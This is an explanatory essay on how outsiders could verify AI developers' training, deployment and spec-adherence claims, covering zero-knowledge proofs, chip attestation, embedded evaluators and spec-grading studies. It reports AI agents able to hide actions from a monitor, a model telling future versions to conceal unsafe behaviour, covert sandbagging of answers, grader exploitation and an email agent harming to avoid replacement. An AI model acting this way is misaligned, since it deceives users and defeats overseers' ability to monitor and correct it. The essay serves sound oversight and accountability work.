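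The experiments used GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Pythia research models with up to 1 billion parameters. The memorisation effect became clearer in the larger Pythia models. Choi and colleagues report that their checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation used in the original run. The developer has to show the verifier its data and parameters and trust the verifier to keep them secret. The public also has to trust the verifier to be honest. The scheme is a set of heuristics, which Choi and colleagues present as a first proposal and do not claim to have proved secure.

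Memorisation tests are more useful for checking data than for checking an objective. They can reveal which text went into training, but not what the developer rewarded the model for doing with it. If the chatbot company used exactly the prompts and answers it declared but scored the answers with a different reward model, a memorisation test might well miss the switch. Re-running a segment of training would still expose it. However, Choi and colleagues formally define the problem as verifying only the dataset, and they list the loss function among the settings of the run. Shavit had earlier defined the stricter problem of verifying those settings too, but did not solve it. An outsider who wants to confirm a stated objective needs a solution to that stricter problem.

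### Proofs that keep the training private

All the methods so far require a company to show its data and parameters to someone. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this. It is a file that anyone can check to confirm that a given program, run on given inputs, produced a given output, without the inputs being revealed. To make one, software rewrites the computation as a huge system of equations that all hold only if every step was correct. It then produces a compact proof that the developer has numbers satisfying all of them. The chance of forging such a proof is negligible under standard cryptographic assumptions, and checking it usually takes much less computation than repeating the original work, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) of how cryptographic tools and AI might be combined.

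In training, the inputs are the starting model and the data the developer committed to, the program is the declared training procedure, and the output is the finished model. The proof covers every step, so a single altered segment among 10,000 would make it fail. That is much better than a 3 per cent chance of detection, but producing the proof takes an enormous amount of extra computation. In 2023 Choi and colleagues dismissed such cryptographic methods as impractically slow.

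Researchers have since made proofs of training faster. Kaizen produces zero-knowledge proofs for training deep neural networks, and these cover the rule that turns each step's loss into changes to the parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) addresses fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing language model further on a smaller dataset. It reduces the computation needed for the proof by using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The proof shows that the released model came from a public starting model by the declared procedure and from data that the developer committed to. It can also show that the developer kept to declared limits on how much data it took from each source.

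Akgül and colleagues report that proving one training step took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds, with texts of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). At that speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take roughly two to four days. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes, and anyone could check it in less than a fifth of a second. The equations require simplified arithmetic, which made the model slightly worse and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 per cent. These figures are the developers' own, from a preprint whose introduction includes an unrelated passage on Wi-Fi gesture recognition, and it would be unwise to rely on them until another group reproduces them. Even if they are right, they apply only to a small set of added parameters. The proof does not cover the earlier training of the public model the developers started from, which was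 by far the larger job.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the outsider no longer has to trust an auditor with secrets or take the company's word about the computation. The outsider must still trust the cryptography, the software that rewrote the training as equations, and whatever happened before the proof began. Allen and colleagues illustrate this last point with a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can guarantee that the report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. Similarly, a proof of training can show that a company used the file of human ratings it committed to, but not that the raters were careful, or even human. It also can't show that the program does what people want, which Allen and colleagues treat as a separate point at which trust may fail.

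### Records signed by the chips

*Attestation* relies on hardware instead. A chip uses a built-in secret key, which its owner cannot read, to sign a statement about which software or model it is running. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Such chips are already on sale, mostly for companies that want to protect their data while processing it on someone else's machines.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending attestation to entire training runs. In this design, called flexHEG, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, which signs a "receipt" for each piece of work, recording what data the chip processed and how. When one chip sends an intermediate result to another, the receipt goes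 with it, so an auditor can trace the finished model back to its random starting parameters.

The chips could also combine receipts to protect the developer's secrets. If three chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to a model, the combined receipt could show a total of 9 units, or only that the total was below 10. Receipts could also contain fingerprints of the training data, which an auditor could compare with the fingerprints the developer published before the run. The chips would make the record during training, so nobody would have to re-run a sample of it, and altering one segment would leave its own receipt.

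All this depends on the outsider trusting the enclosure, the guarantee processor, its software and the factories that supplied them. Petrie and colleagues want the designs to be public and the device to erase its signing key if anyone tries to open the enclosure. They still think early versions would need occasional physical inspections, because it would be unreasonable to assume that new tamper protection has no flaws. The first systems might use little more than locks, seals and security cameras. FlexHEG is still a proposal, so no one has used it on a model of any size or measured its cost. Its designers expect the necessary security and software could take several years to develop.

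### Why a constitution is harder to check than a formula

The methods above suit an objective that is a formula, because the formula is part of the training code. Proving that the company ran the code on the declared data therefore also proves that it trained on the formula. A constitution, however, affects the parameters only through other models and people.

In the gpt-oss-20b experiment, other models turned a constitution into examples and scores. An auditor with complete records could confirm each stage, including that the judge produced the recorded scores with this constitution in its instructions and that those scores changed the parameters as declared. But if the judge misapplied a rule, it would misapply it the same way during the audit, and the re-run would match the record. To find the mistake, someone has to read many of the answers and scores and check them against the constitution.

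Petrie and colleagues think it would currently be difficult to verify what goals a developer trained a model to follow, partly because models may not have precisely defined goals. They suggest that it may be possible to verify that a developer used a particular method to train a model to follow a specific constitution or model spec, since the necessary information could in principle be derived from what the chips record. They call how to do this in practice, especially without exposing the developer's secrets, "still an open problem".

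Secrecy is difficult because a flexHEG chip would keep the details of a run private only if it could work out by itself, from the receipts, whether a claim is true. A chip can check that a run used less than a given amount of computation, but it can't check that the graders applied the constitution fairly, at least until somebody defines that in precise technical terms. As a fallback, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a representative of the verifier could read the detailed records under supervision and take away only what he or she can remember. They add that an AI agent might one day do the reading, which could make the developer more confident that only the conclusion would be disclosed.

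Developers also make choices during training that no published objective mentions. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a proposal by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, describes how a developer may respond when a model starts exploiting a faulty grader. The developer may repair the grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or continue the run and add examples intended to overwrite the behaviour. Either response can be sensible. But a developer that repeatedly adjusts the training because it dislikes something in the model is steering the result through a process that no loss function describes.

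Apollo Research worries most about how developers react to a model's written reasoning. If they respond to alarming reasoning by training on examples of nicer-looking reasoning, then after enough rounds the effect is hard to distinguish from rewarding the model directly for reasoning that looks good. The cryptographic methods would not necessarily help here. A company might try five ways of continuing a run, keep the one it liked best and hand over only that one's record. Every segment in the record would re-run correctly, but the auditor would not learn why the company had abandoned the other four.

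Apollo Research therefore proposes "process reviews", in which the developer keeps a log of each intervention and what prompted it, then shares the log with outside reviewers. It thinks developers would agree to this more readily than to sharing their training data, since the log could leave out most commercial secrets. The bigger obstacle is that nobody yet knows how much steering of this kind is acceptable, so reviewers would have no standard to apply. They would also depend on the developer to record everything it did.

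### Showing that no further training took place

A genuine record of one training run does not rule out another. The chatbot company could train a model exactly as declared, pass the audit, and then fine-tune a copy with its hidden reward. Outsiders might notice if they could compare the model in use with the one the auditors examined, which is a different kind of check. To verify the broader claim that the company trained nothing else, including any special version for its executives, the auditors would have to know what all its chips were used for.

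Petrie and colleagues call this *compute accounting*, a term they credit to Baker and colleagues. The developer collects receipts for every job in its data centres and shows that no job contributed to undeclared training. It also shows that the jobs account for all the computing the chips could have done in that time. The chips would have to produce receipts even for idle hours.

Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, which can do 30,000 chip-days of work in 30 days. Its receipts show 18,000 chip-days of declared training, 9,000 spent answering users and 2,400 idle, for a total of 29,400. The missing 600 chip-days are only 2 per cent of capacity, but they are equivalent to 20 chips running for the whole month, which could be plenty for fine-tuning a copy of the model. Even if all the receipts are genuine, they do not support the company's claim.

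The accounts also have to include every chip the company can use. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that developers might run secret projects at other sites, and they expect that a serious international scheme would need to register powerful chips and monitor the factories that make them. A developer who can copy a model's parameters out of the monitored hardware could also fine-tune the copy elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues think this would be unlikely to improve the model's capabilities more than about ten times more computing power would have, and that regulators could allow for it by setting cautious limits. But their estimate covers only capability. Teaching an existing model to favour somebody may take very little computation, so the accounts would need to be much more exact to rule it out. Alternatively, the chips could encrypt the parameters so that only approved devices could run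 them.

### Sending people in to look

Chip receipts are still only a proposal, but two AI companies have promised to let outside experts inspect their work. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would admit *embedded evaluators*, independent specialists who would work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

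An evaluator with that access could compare a constitution with the examples and scores that came from it, a task that cryptography handles worst. But the outsider would have to trust the evaluator's competence and independence, and the early arrangements leave room for doubt about the choice of evaluators and what they may publish. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly and with which it already has a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against choosing firms that do other significant business with the companies they assess.

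OpenAI had already tried outside review on a small scale. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers examined the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents, not the training of a model. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

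On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for the first stage of the new programme. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will assess the quality of the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls *subversion*. It will assess four claims:

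1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

To assess the claim about incentives, which concerns the training signal, Apollo Research will see relevant code and datasets, and records of reinforcement learning that include the model's available reasoning and the rewards it received. It will also be able to question intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The checkpoints matter because a tendency to scheme might appear partway through training and no longer be visible when testers receive the finished model, as Apollo argued in July. If Apollo finds such a tendency, the training data may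 help to show whether it came from one broken dataset, which the developer could fix fairly easily, or from a slight pressure across hundreds of training tasks.

There is some reason to check what happens during training, because UA.News reports that OpenAI said its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

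A favourable verdict on incentives would not show that OpenAI trained its models on its stated objective. Training can reward a chatbot for flattering people, or for keeping them on the site, without rewarding it for working against its developers. In its spec, OpenAI promises not to optimise responses for revenue. An evaluator who could see all the reward signals would be well placed to test that promise, but it is not among Apollo's four claims. thezvi complains more generally that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

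He also thinks the access falls well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides. OpenAI can also withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired described the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. They are not neutral, but the terms thezvi quotes support much of their complaint.

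Apollo will publish two reports, one of them on training incentives, and will state which questions it could not assess. It can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions, but readers will have to trust its account of what the evidence showed.

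## Checking that the system in use is the one described

Even if the chatbot company trained its model exactly as it said it would, with embedded evaluators watching, its engineers could still edit the system prompt or quietly send requests to a different model. They might also use a *classifier*, a program that sorts requests into categories, to treat one category differently.

Such changes are often well meant. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that updating the system prompt on claude.ai, the company's own chat service, largely fixed this. A business offering either model under its own system prompt would not get the fix unless it added similar instructions.

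Users can't see when a provider swaps models either. In *Verified Execution of GPT, Bert, CLIP, and more*, the computer scientist Daniel Kang (2023) mentions speculation that OpenAI was saving money by running ChatGPT on cheaper models. He does not say whether this was true, and users had no way to find out.

### Old instructions in Grok's prompt

On 8 July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said that it wanted Grok to give "helpful and truthful responses to users" and that the cause of the behaviour was "independent of the underlying language model".

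xAI traced the problem to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* recounts. The update changed code that runs before a request reaches the chatbot, and it brought back outdated instructions on how to interpret people's posts. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI said the update led Grok to draw on existing posts by X users even when those posts were extremist. It stayed live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code, reworked the system and began publishing the new prompt on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

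This is the company's own account of software that outsiders could not inspect. Even if it is accurate, the model may have contributed more to the problem than the company suggested in its apology. The line about political correctness does not mention Hitler, and a different model with the same instructions might not have praised him. Musk gave a somewhat different explanation on 9 July, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

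It is also unclear whether anyone broke a rule in July. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* describes the change as unauthorised, whereas xAI blamed an update that had gone wrong. Two months earlier, xAI had blamed an employee's unauthorised prompt change when Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. It promised to publish the prompt and to stop employees from changing it without permission. But a rule about who may edit the prompt will not stop an authorised engineer from making a mistake.

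### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made its change on purpose and announced it. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document of test results and safety disclosures. One paragraph covered requests for help building the most advanced language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that when a classifier detected such a request, the system would still answer but would deliberately give a worse answer, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. By contrast, Fable openly passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model.

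Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* quotes the methods Anthropic listed. The company could modify the prompt, use *steering vectors* (numbers added to a model's internal calculations as it runs to push it towards or away from some behaviour), or use a small set of extra parameters, trained separately and switched on when needed.

Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that classifiers would stop the people most willing to break those terms from benefiting. Presumably it hid the weakening because a visible refusal would lead them to rephrase their requests.

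Forethought argues that the policy plausibly conflicted with Claude's constitution, which says that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". (To sandbag is to underperform on purpose.) The user would receive the same weakened answer whether Claude or other software did the sandbagging. A literal reader could still object that other software did it here, while the constitution describes what Anthropic trains Claude to do.

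The policy lasted about two days. Researchers, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety, objected that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them that it won't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Now, when a request in Anthropic's apps triggers the classifier, it goes to the latest Claude Opus model and the user sees a notice. Software that connects to Fable directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has opted into an automatic switch. Anthropic warned that while it refined its classifiers, they might flag harmless requests more often.

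An auditor who compared Fable with its public system card on 9 June would have found that it worked as described, but one who compared it with the constitution, also public, might have reported a violation. Anthropic has since rewritten the card. The changelog records the revision, but the original paragraph is gone. To check a system as it was on a given day, an outsider needs a dated copy of what the developer published about it, as well as a record of the system itself.

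People could object to the hidden limits only because Anthropic had disclosed them. Forethought points out that a company could use the same technique secretly, and could turn it on and off much faster than it could retrain a model. The company could also target a single political party or person. A chatbot trained to be impartial might favour a particular company whenever a classifier detected a relevant question. Governments could press companies to make such changes, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

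### Published prompts and signed fingerprints

A published system prompt lets anyone look for bad instructions, but readers have to trust the operator that it is the one in use. Chan suggests using attestation to check this. An outsider could compare the signed fingerprint of the running prompt with that of the published text. He adds that this might slow the system down, and that a developer might be more willing to accept the slowdown if it knew its competitors were doing the same.

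If xAI had used attestation in July 2025, the comparison could have exposed the change as soon as the update went live, provided that the fingerprint covered everything the model received. According to xAI, code upstream of the chatbot inserted the old instructions, so a fingerprint of a file called "system prompt" might have matched throughout the 16 hours. If xAI had published the old instructions, attestation would have confirmed that they were in use, but a reader might not have predicted how Grok would act on them.

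Attestation can also cover the model's parameters. If the hardware confirms that the running model has the published fingerprint, users know that it is the same model they used yesterday, or the one that auditors tested, but the rest of the system may differ. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical parameters, yet Anthropic reports that Fable performs about as well as the older Opus 4.8 on tasks that trigger its safeguards. All three methods for secretly weakening Fable's answers would have left the main parameters, and therefore their fingerprint, unchanged.

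The user also needs to know that the answer came from the machine that signed the statement. A company with a thousand attested machines could still answer a few selected users from an unattested one. To rule this out, the attested machine itself has to sign each answer or set up the encrypted connection with the user.

The table shows which changes each check would normally expose. The last column assumes that the auditor happens to pick an affected answer and that the change altered the answer's wording.

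| Change made while the system runs | Published prompt alone | Attested prompt | Attested parameters | Recomputed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text added to the prompt | No | Yes, if the fingerprint covers all the text the model receives | No | Yes |
| Different model substituted | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steering vector applied | No | No | No | Yes |
| Small set of parameters added | No | No | Only if the fingerprint covers additions | Yes |

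### Recomputing answers

To recompute an answer, an auditor runs the declared model on the same request and compares the result with what the user received. The auditor also needs the random seed, because chatbots usually choose each word partly at random. Even with the same seed, the result may differ, because servers process many requests together and the grouping can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. The chip rounds as it adds, so a different order can slightly change the total. If two candidate words have probabilities of 0.30001 and 0.30000, a change that small may affect which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ too.

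Operators can avoid this with *deterministic inference*, which means running a model so that the same input always gives the same output. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Audrey Tang (2026) proposes combining it with a fingerprint in the model's name. Tang notes that the "Model 4.5" people use today and the "Model 4.5" they use tomorrow might be different models. A fingerprint alone would not solve this, since an operator could attach it to any model. But if an auditor runs the model that has this fingerprint and gets exactly the answer the user got, the operator very probably used that model.

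The auditor should recompute the answer from what the user typed, not from the operator's log of what the model received. If the system secretly added an instruction to give a weaker answer, the log would include that instruction, and a recomputation from it would match the answer the user received. A recomputation from the user's own words, the published prompt and the declared model would not match.

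As in checks on training, random sampling can easily miss rare changes. If a hidden change affected 0.03 per cent of answers, the share Anthropic estimated for Fable, an auditor who recomputed 300 randomly chosen answers would have only about a 9 per cent chance of finding an affected one. The auditor would need to recompute about 10,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If the change targeted one person, random sampling would almost certainly miss it, and that person would have to bring the suspicious answers to the auditor. To keep the auditor's choice unpredictable, the operator could publish a fingerprint of each answer when sending it, and the auditor could choose which answers to check afterwards.

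Whoever reruns the model also needs a copy of it. Zero-knowledge proofs remove this requirement, because the operator can run the model itself and prove the result. In May 2023, Kang could produce such proofs for GPT-2, then four years old, and two other small models. With either method, if a chatbot searches the web, the auditor also needs a trustworthy record of what the search returned at that moment, because the results are part of the chatbot's input.

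### A spec for the whole system

An auditor who recomputed one of Fable's secretly weakened answers would get a match if the recomputation included the classifier and the weakening, and a mismatch otherwise. Whether it should include them depends on what the company has promised. Forethought therefore proposes that companies extend their model specs to cover the whole deployment.

A company could do this by declaring that its existing model spec or constitution applies equally to the model and to any system built around it. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have argued that a separate program did the sandbagging. Or the company could write a separate *system spec* describing how its AI systems operate as a whole. It would presumably cover which models answer which requests, what the classifiers look for and what happens when they find it.

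The second option is weaker, because a company could write a policy of secretly degrading answers into its system spec and then follow the spec. Forethought partly deals with this by asking companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions triggered by particular requests, and to announce disclosed ones prominently. A paragraph deep in a system card would not be prominent enough. Employees could then reasonably blow the whistle on a hidden intervention, just as they might on a violation of the model spec.

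Forethought concedes that such pledges offer only "rather weak" protection and hopes that outside verification will follow. The pledges would also bind only the company that made them, and many people use a model through another business's product, with that business's prompt and sometimes its own fine-tuning. Chan thinks the public might learn more from such a business's spec than from the original developer's, because the business knows what its product is for. For example, a legal advice service could state how it handles particular legal questions, which the maker of a general-purpose model is unlikely to do.

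### X's ranking algorithm

X has repeatedly published details of its main ranking system, and has revealed more than most companies do about a product in use. On 31 March 2023, when the network was still called Twitter, it released code for the "For You" feed, which chooses and orders the posts each user sees. CSMaP found from this code that paying subscribers' posts could get twice the score among people who did not follow them and four times the score among people who did.

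However, nobody could reproduce a feed from the code. As an analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains, the code does not directly specify how to rank posts. Models learn this from data on users' past engagement, and Twitter released neither the models nor the data. Critics therefore told Fortune that the release was "completely dishonest" (Robison, 2023, *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation*). That seems too harsh, since Twitter had good reason to withhold data that included people's private activity.

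Shortly after the release, Twitter edited the public copy on GitHub to delete code that measured how often the service showed posts from particular groups of users. Outsiders could not tell whether Twitter had also stopped taking these measurements on its own servers.

On 19 January 2026, X published the code for a new version in which a model based on Grok replaced many hand-written rules, according to the trade publication PPC Land. In May, X (2026) added a version of the ranking process that outsiders could run from start to finish. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, a larger release in August included filters and the weights given to different ranking signals, and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger. X also introduced a page called "Under the Hood", where people who post at least ten times a month can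 download a file showing any labels X has applied to their account or posts.

These releases make it much easier to judge the design. Outsiders can use the weights to work out how much a change in one signal would move a post. But commenters on Slashdot immediately asked how anyone could know that X runs the code it published, and one suspected that the general code was genuine but left out the "levers" that staff can pull. Someone who runs the public code would still have to connect its output to the feed that a real user received to show what X does. The labels file doesn't make that connection, because it is the company's own report on itself.

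Kang, Gan and colleagues had proposed a way to make the connection in April 2023, in *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml*. Twitter would publish a fingerprint *C* of its ranking model and keep the model's parameters *w* secret. For any user and post, it would supply the input features *F* (such as past likes), the model's output *O* and a zero-knowledge proof that

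there are parameters *w* with fingerprint *C* for which the model turns *F* into *O*.

The model outputs predicted probabilities, which the system combines into the post's score. Kang and colleagues built a demonstration using Twitter's published ranking design. Making a proof took long enough that they prepared three in advance, but checking one took 8.4 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop. Twitter had not released its model's parameters, so the demonstration could not cover the model that ranked real feeds.

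Kang and colleagues also describe a spot check for hidden censorship. A user who suspects that the feed is suppressing a friend's post can ask for proofs of the scores that the ranking model gave to that post and to those that did appear. If the visible posts scored 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 and the missing one scored 0.65, something other than the ranking model kept it out. The cause might be censorship, an ordinary filter against abuse, or an earlier stage of the system that never picked the post as a candidate. They did not cover those other stages, though they thought other cryptographic tools could.

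The proof also takes the input features as given, so Twitter could lower a post's score by recording false ones. Users could check the features that describe their own activity, but they would have much more trouble checking features that depend on other people's activity. The fingerprint must be the same for everybody, or Twitter could commit to one model for most people and another for a few. A follow-up paper, *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), extends the approach to audits in which a company keeps its parameters and data secret and reveals only the model's architecture.

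In August 2026, after SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) asked for help with releasing the X code, Tang wrote that releasing the running parameters alone could lead to fraud and "would not even pin which system was released". The fraud would presumably come from spammers, who could test their posts against the real model until they found ones that scored well. Tang's view is fairly critical but not disinterested, since Tang also works with X on a project for adding context to viral posts.

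Tang draws a comparison with commercial operating systems. Their makers keep control of the software, but each component now normally has a fingerprint, so people can tell whether two copies are the same. AI companies publish test results in system cards without anything similar, and outsiders can't confirm that the tested system is the one they use or that the record of the tests is complete. Tang proposes that companies run the tests on attested hardware that keeps full transcripts and fingerprints of every input. If a company tested one model and released another, their fingerprints would not match.

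To let people check the secret parts eventually, the company would set a release schedule in advance and place a copy of the deployed system in escrow. The copy might be released once publicly available models surpass it on every risk the company tracks. Anyone could then recompute the fingerprint and rerun the tests. Until then, Tang suggests, the company could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model produced particular outputs. Without such proofs, if X had secretly buried posts during an election, people might learn of it from the escrowed copy only years after the vote.

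## Testing whether a trained model pursues the stated objective

Suppose the chatbot company passes every check described so far. It trained its model with the reward it declared, and that trained model is the one answering users. The model may still pursue a different goal, because different goals can earn the same rewards in training. The maze program that heads for red things is an imaginary example, but researchers have since produced real ones.

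### The right reward and the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the far right, and the program became good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the program still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, apparently because it had learned to go right.

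An auditor who re-ran this training would have confirmed that the developers rewarded the model only for reaching the coin. Researchers call the failure *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines it as a case in which a model can achieve the intended goal in a new setting but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally, so it also covers models that fall outside the strict definition of an inner alignment failure.

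More varied training can help prevent the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the program pursued it far more reliably. But they knew they had to separate the coin from the right-hand wall. A chatbot's developer would have to guess which of many features the training examples share.

It is difficult to guess what a program has learned to pursue, even in very simple settings. In another of their experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 programs to find coloured shapes in small mazes, some with one target and others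 with two different targets in succession. But when they offered these programs pairs of objects, shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did.

Brown and Young also found that a program retrained on a second target kept some of its preference for features of the first. When the two targets had a feature in common, reversing the order of training could significantly change the program's final preferences. They used these patterns to build a method that predicts a program's preferences from its training history, and it was fairly accurate, even for kinds of training history it had not been fitted to. The method has so far worked only for small programs in mazes, but if something similar worked for large language models, a verified record of training would also be evidence about the learned goal.

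Language models can misgeneralise too. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every rewarded answer was correct, but the models learned to choose answers by their position.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example for model specs. The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec explained it as a preference for affordable things, and the other as a preference for American things. They trained two copies of a small model, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability spec tended to choose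 cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

An auditor who checked only the fine-tuning would have found two identical records. Li and colleagues see this as an opportunity for developers to use such documents to influence what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent this. Training on documents about a spec, followed by fine-tuning, reduced one model's rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent, but the researchers had to test the finished model to learn this.

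### Grading a model against its spec

The most direct test is to compare a model's answers with the document that describes how it should behave. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, automated this as follows:

1. They split each document into separate statements. OpenAI's Model Spec gave 46 and Anthropic's 2023 constitution gave 49. For Google they used 23 rules published in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow.
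2. For each statement, GPT-4.1 thought of situations in which it would matter and wrote prompts. To test whether a model is "rationally optimistic", for instance, one prompt came from a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement.
3. GPT-4.1 tried out the prompts and graded the results from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, spread across the grades so that some would produce good answers and others bad ones. This gave 2,360 prompts.
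4. Sixteen models from six companies answered them.
5. A judge, which was also a language model, received the statement with examples of good and bad answers, and marked each new answer as following the statement or not.
6. The share of answers that passed was the model's adherence rate.

The main result uses each company's own model as both test subject and judge, on the grounds that a company's model should at least satisfy that company's document when the company's own model does the grading. Anthropic scored 81.6 per cent, OpenAI 75.9 per cent and Google 64 per cent. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar figures.

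The researchers deliberately included prompts that cause trouble, so these rates do not mean that Claude broke its constitution in almost a fifth of ordinary conversations. OpenAI's score may also have suffered because the researchers selected prompts based on GPT-4.1's own responses. Google's score is the least informative of the three because, as Chan notes, it is unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to Google's models. The researchers may therefore have tested those models against rules that nobody was training them to follow.

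A low score can also result from a badly worded spec. OpenAI's spec directed models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to do so with a disclaimer and generic advice, without explaining what the advice was for. When several models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, the judges marked them down, even though the situation called for CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the judges' overly literal reading and the spec's imprecise wording. They add that developers increasingly use statements like this one to produce rewards. A developer that trained on the judges' verdicts would have taught its models to be less helpful in an emergency.

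The models in SpecEval are now old, and newer ones seem to do better. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's spec into 197. SpecEval graded single answers, whereas Jakkli and colleagues used Petri, an auditing program from Anthropic, to hold longer conversations that pressured the model to break a rule. They also searched separately for simple failures that Petri might miss, then checked each suspected violation against the relevant document.

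| Document | Older model | Violation rate | Newer model | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | GPT-4o | 11.7% | GPT-5.2 | 3.6% |

The severity of the worst violation of OpenAI's spec also fell, from 10 out of 10 to 7. The remaining failures included inventing precise figures, taking irreversible actions while working as an agent, and keeping up a human persona when a user asked whether the model was an AI. Jakkli and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from training on the documents and how much from better training in general. They add that the newer models may also be better at recognising tests.

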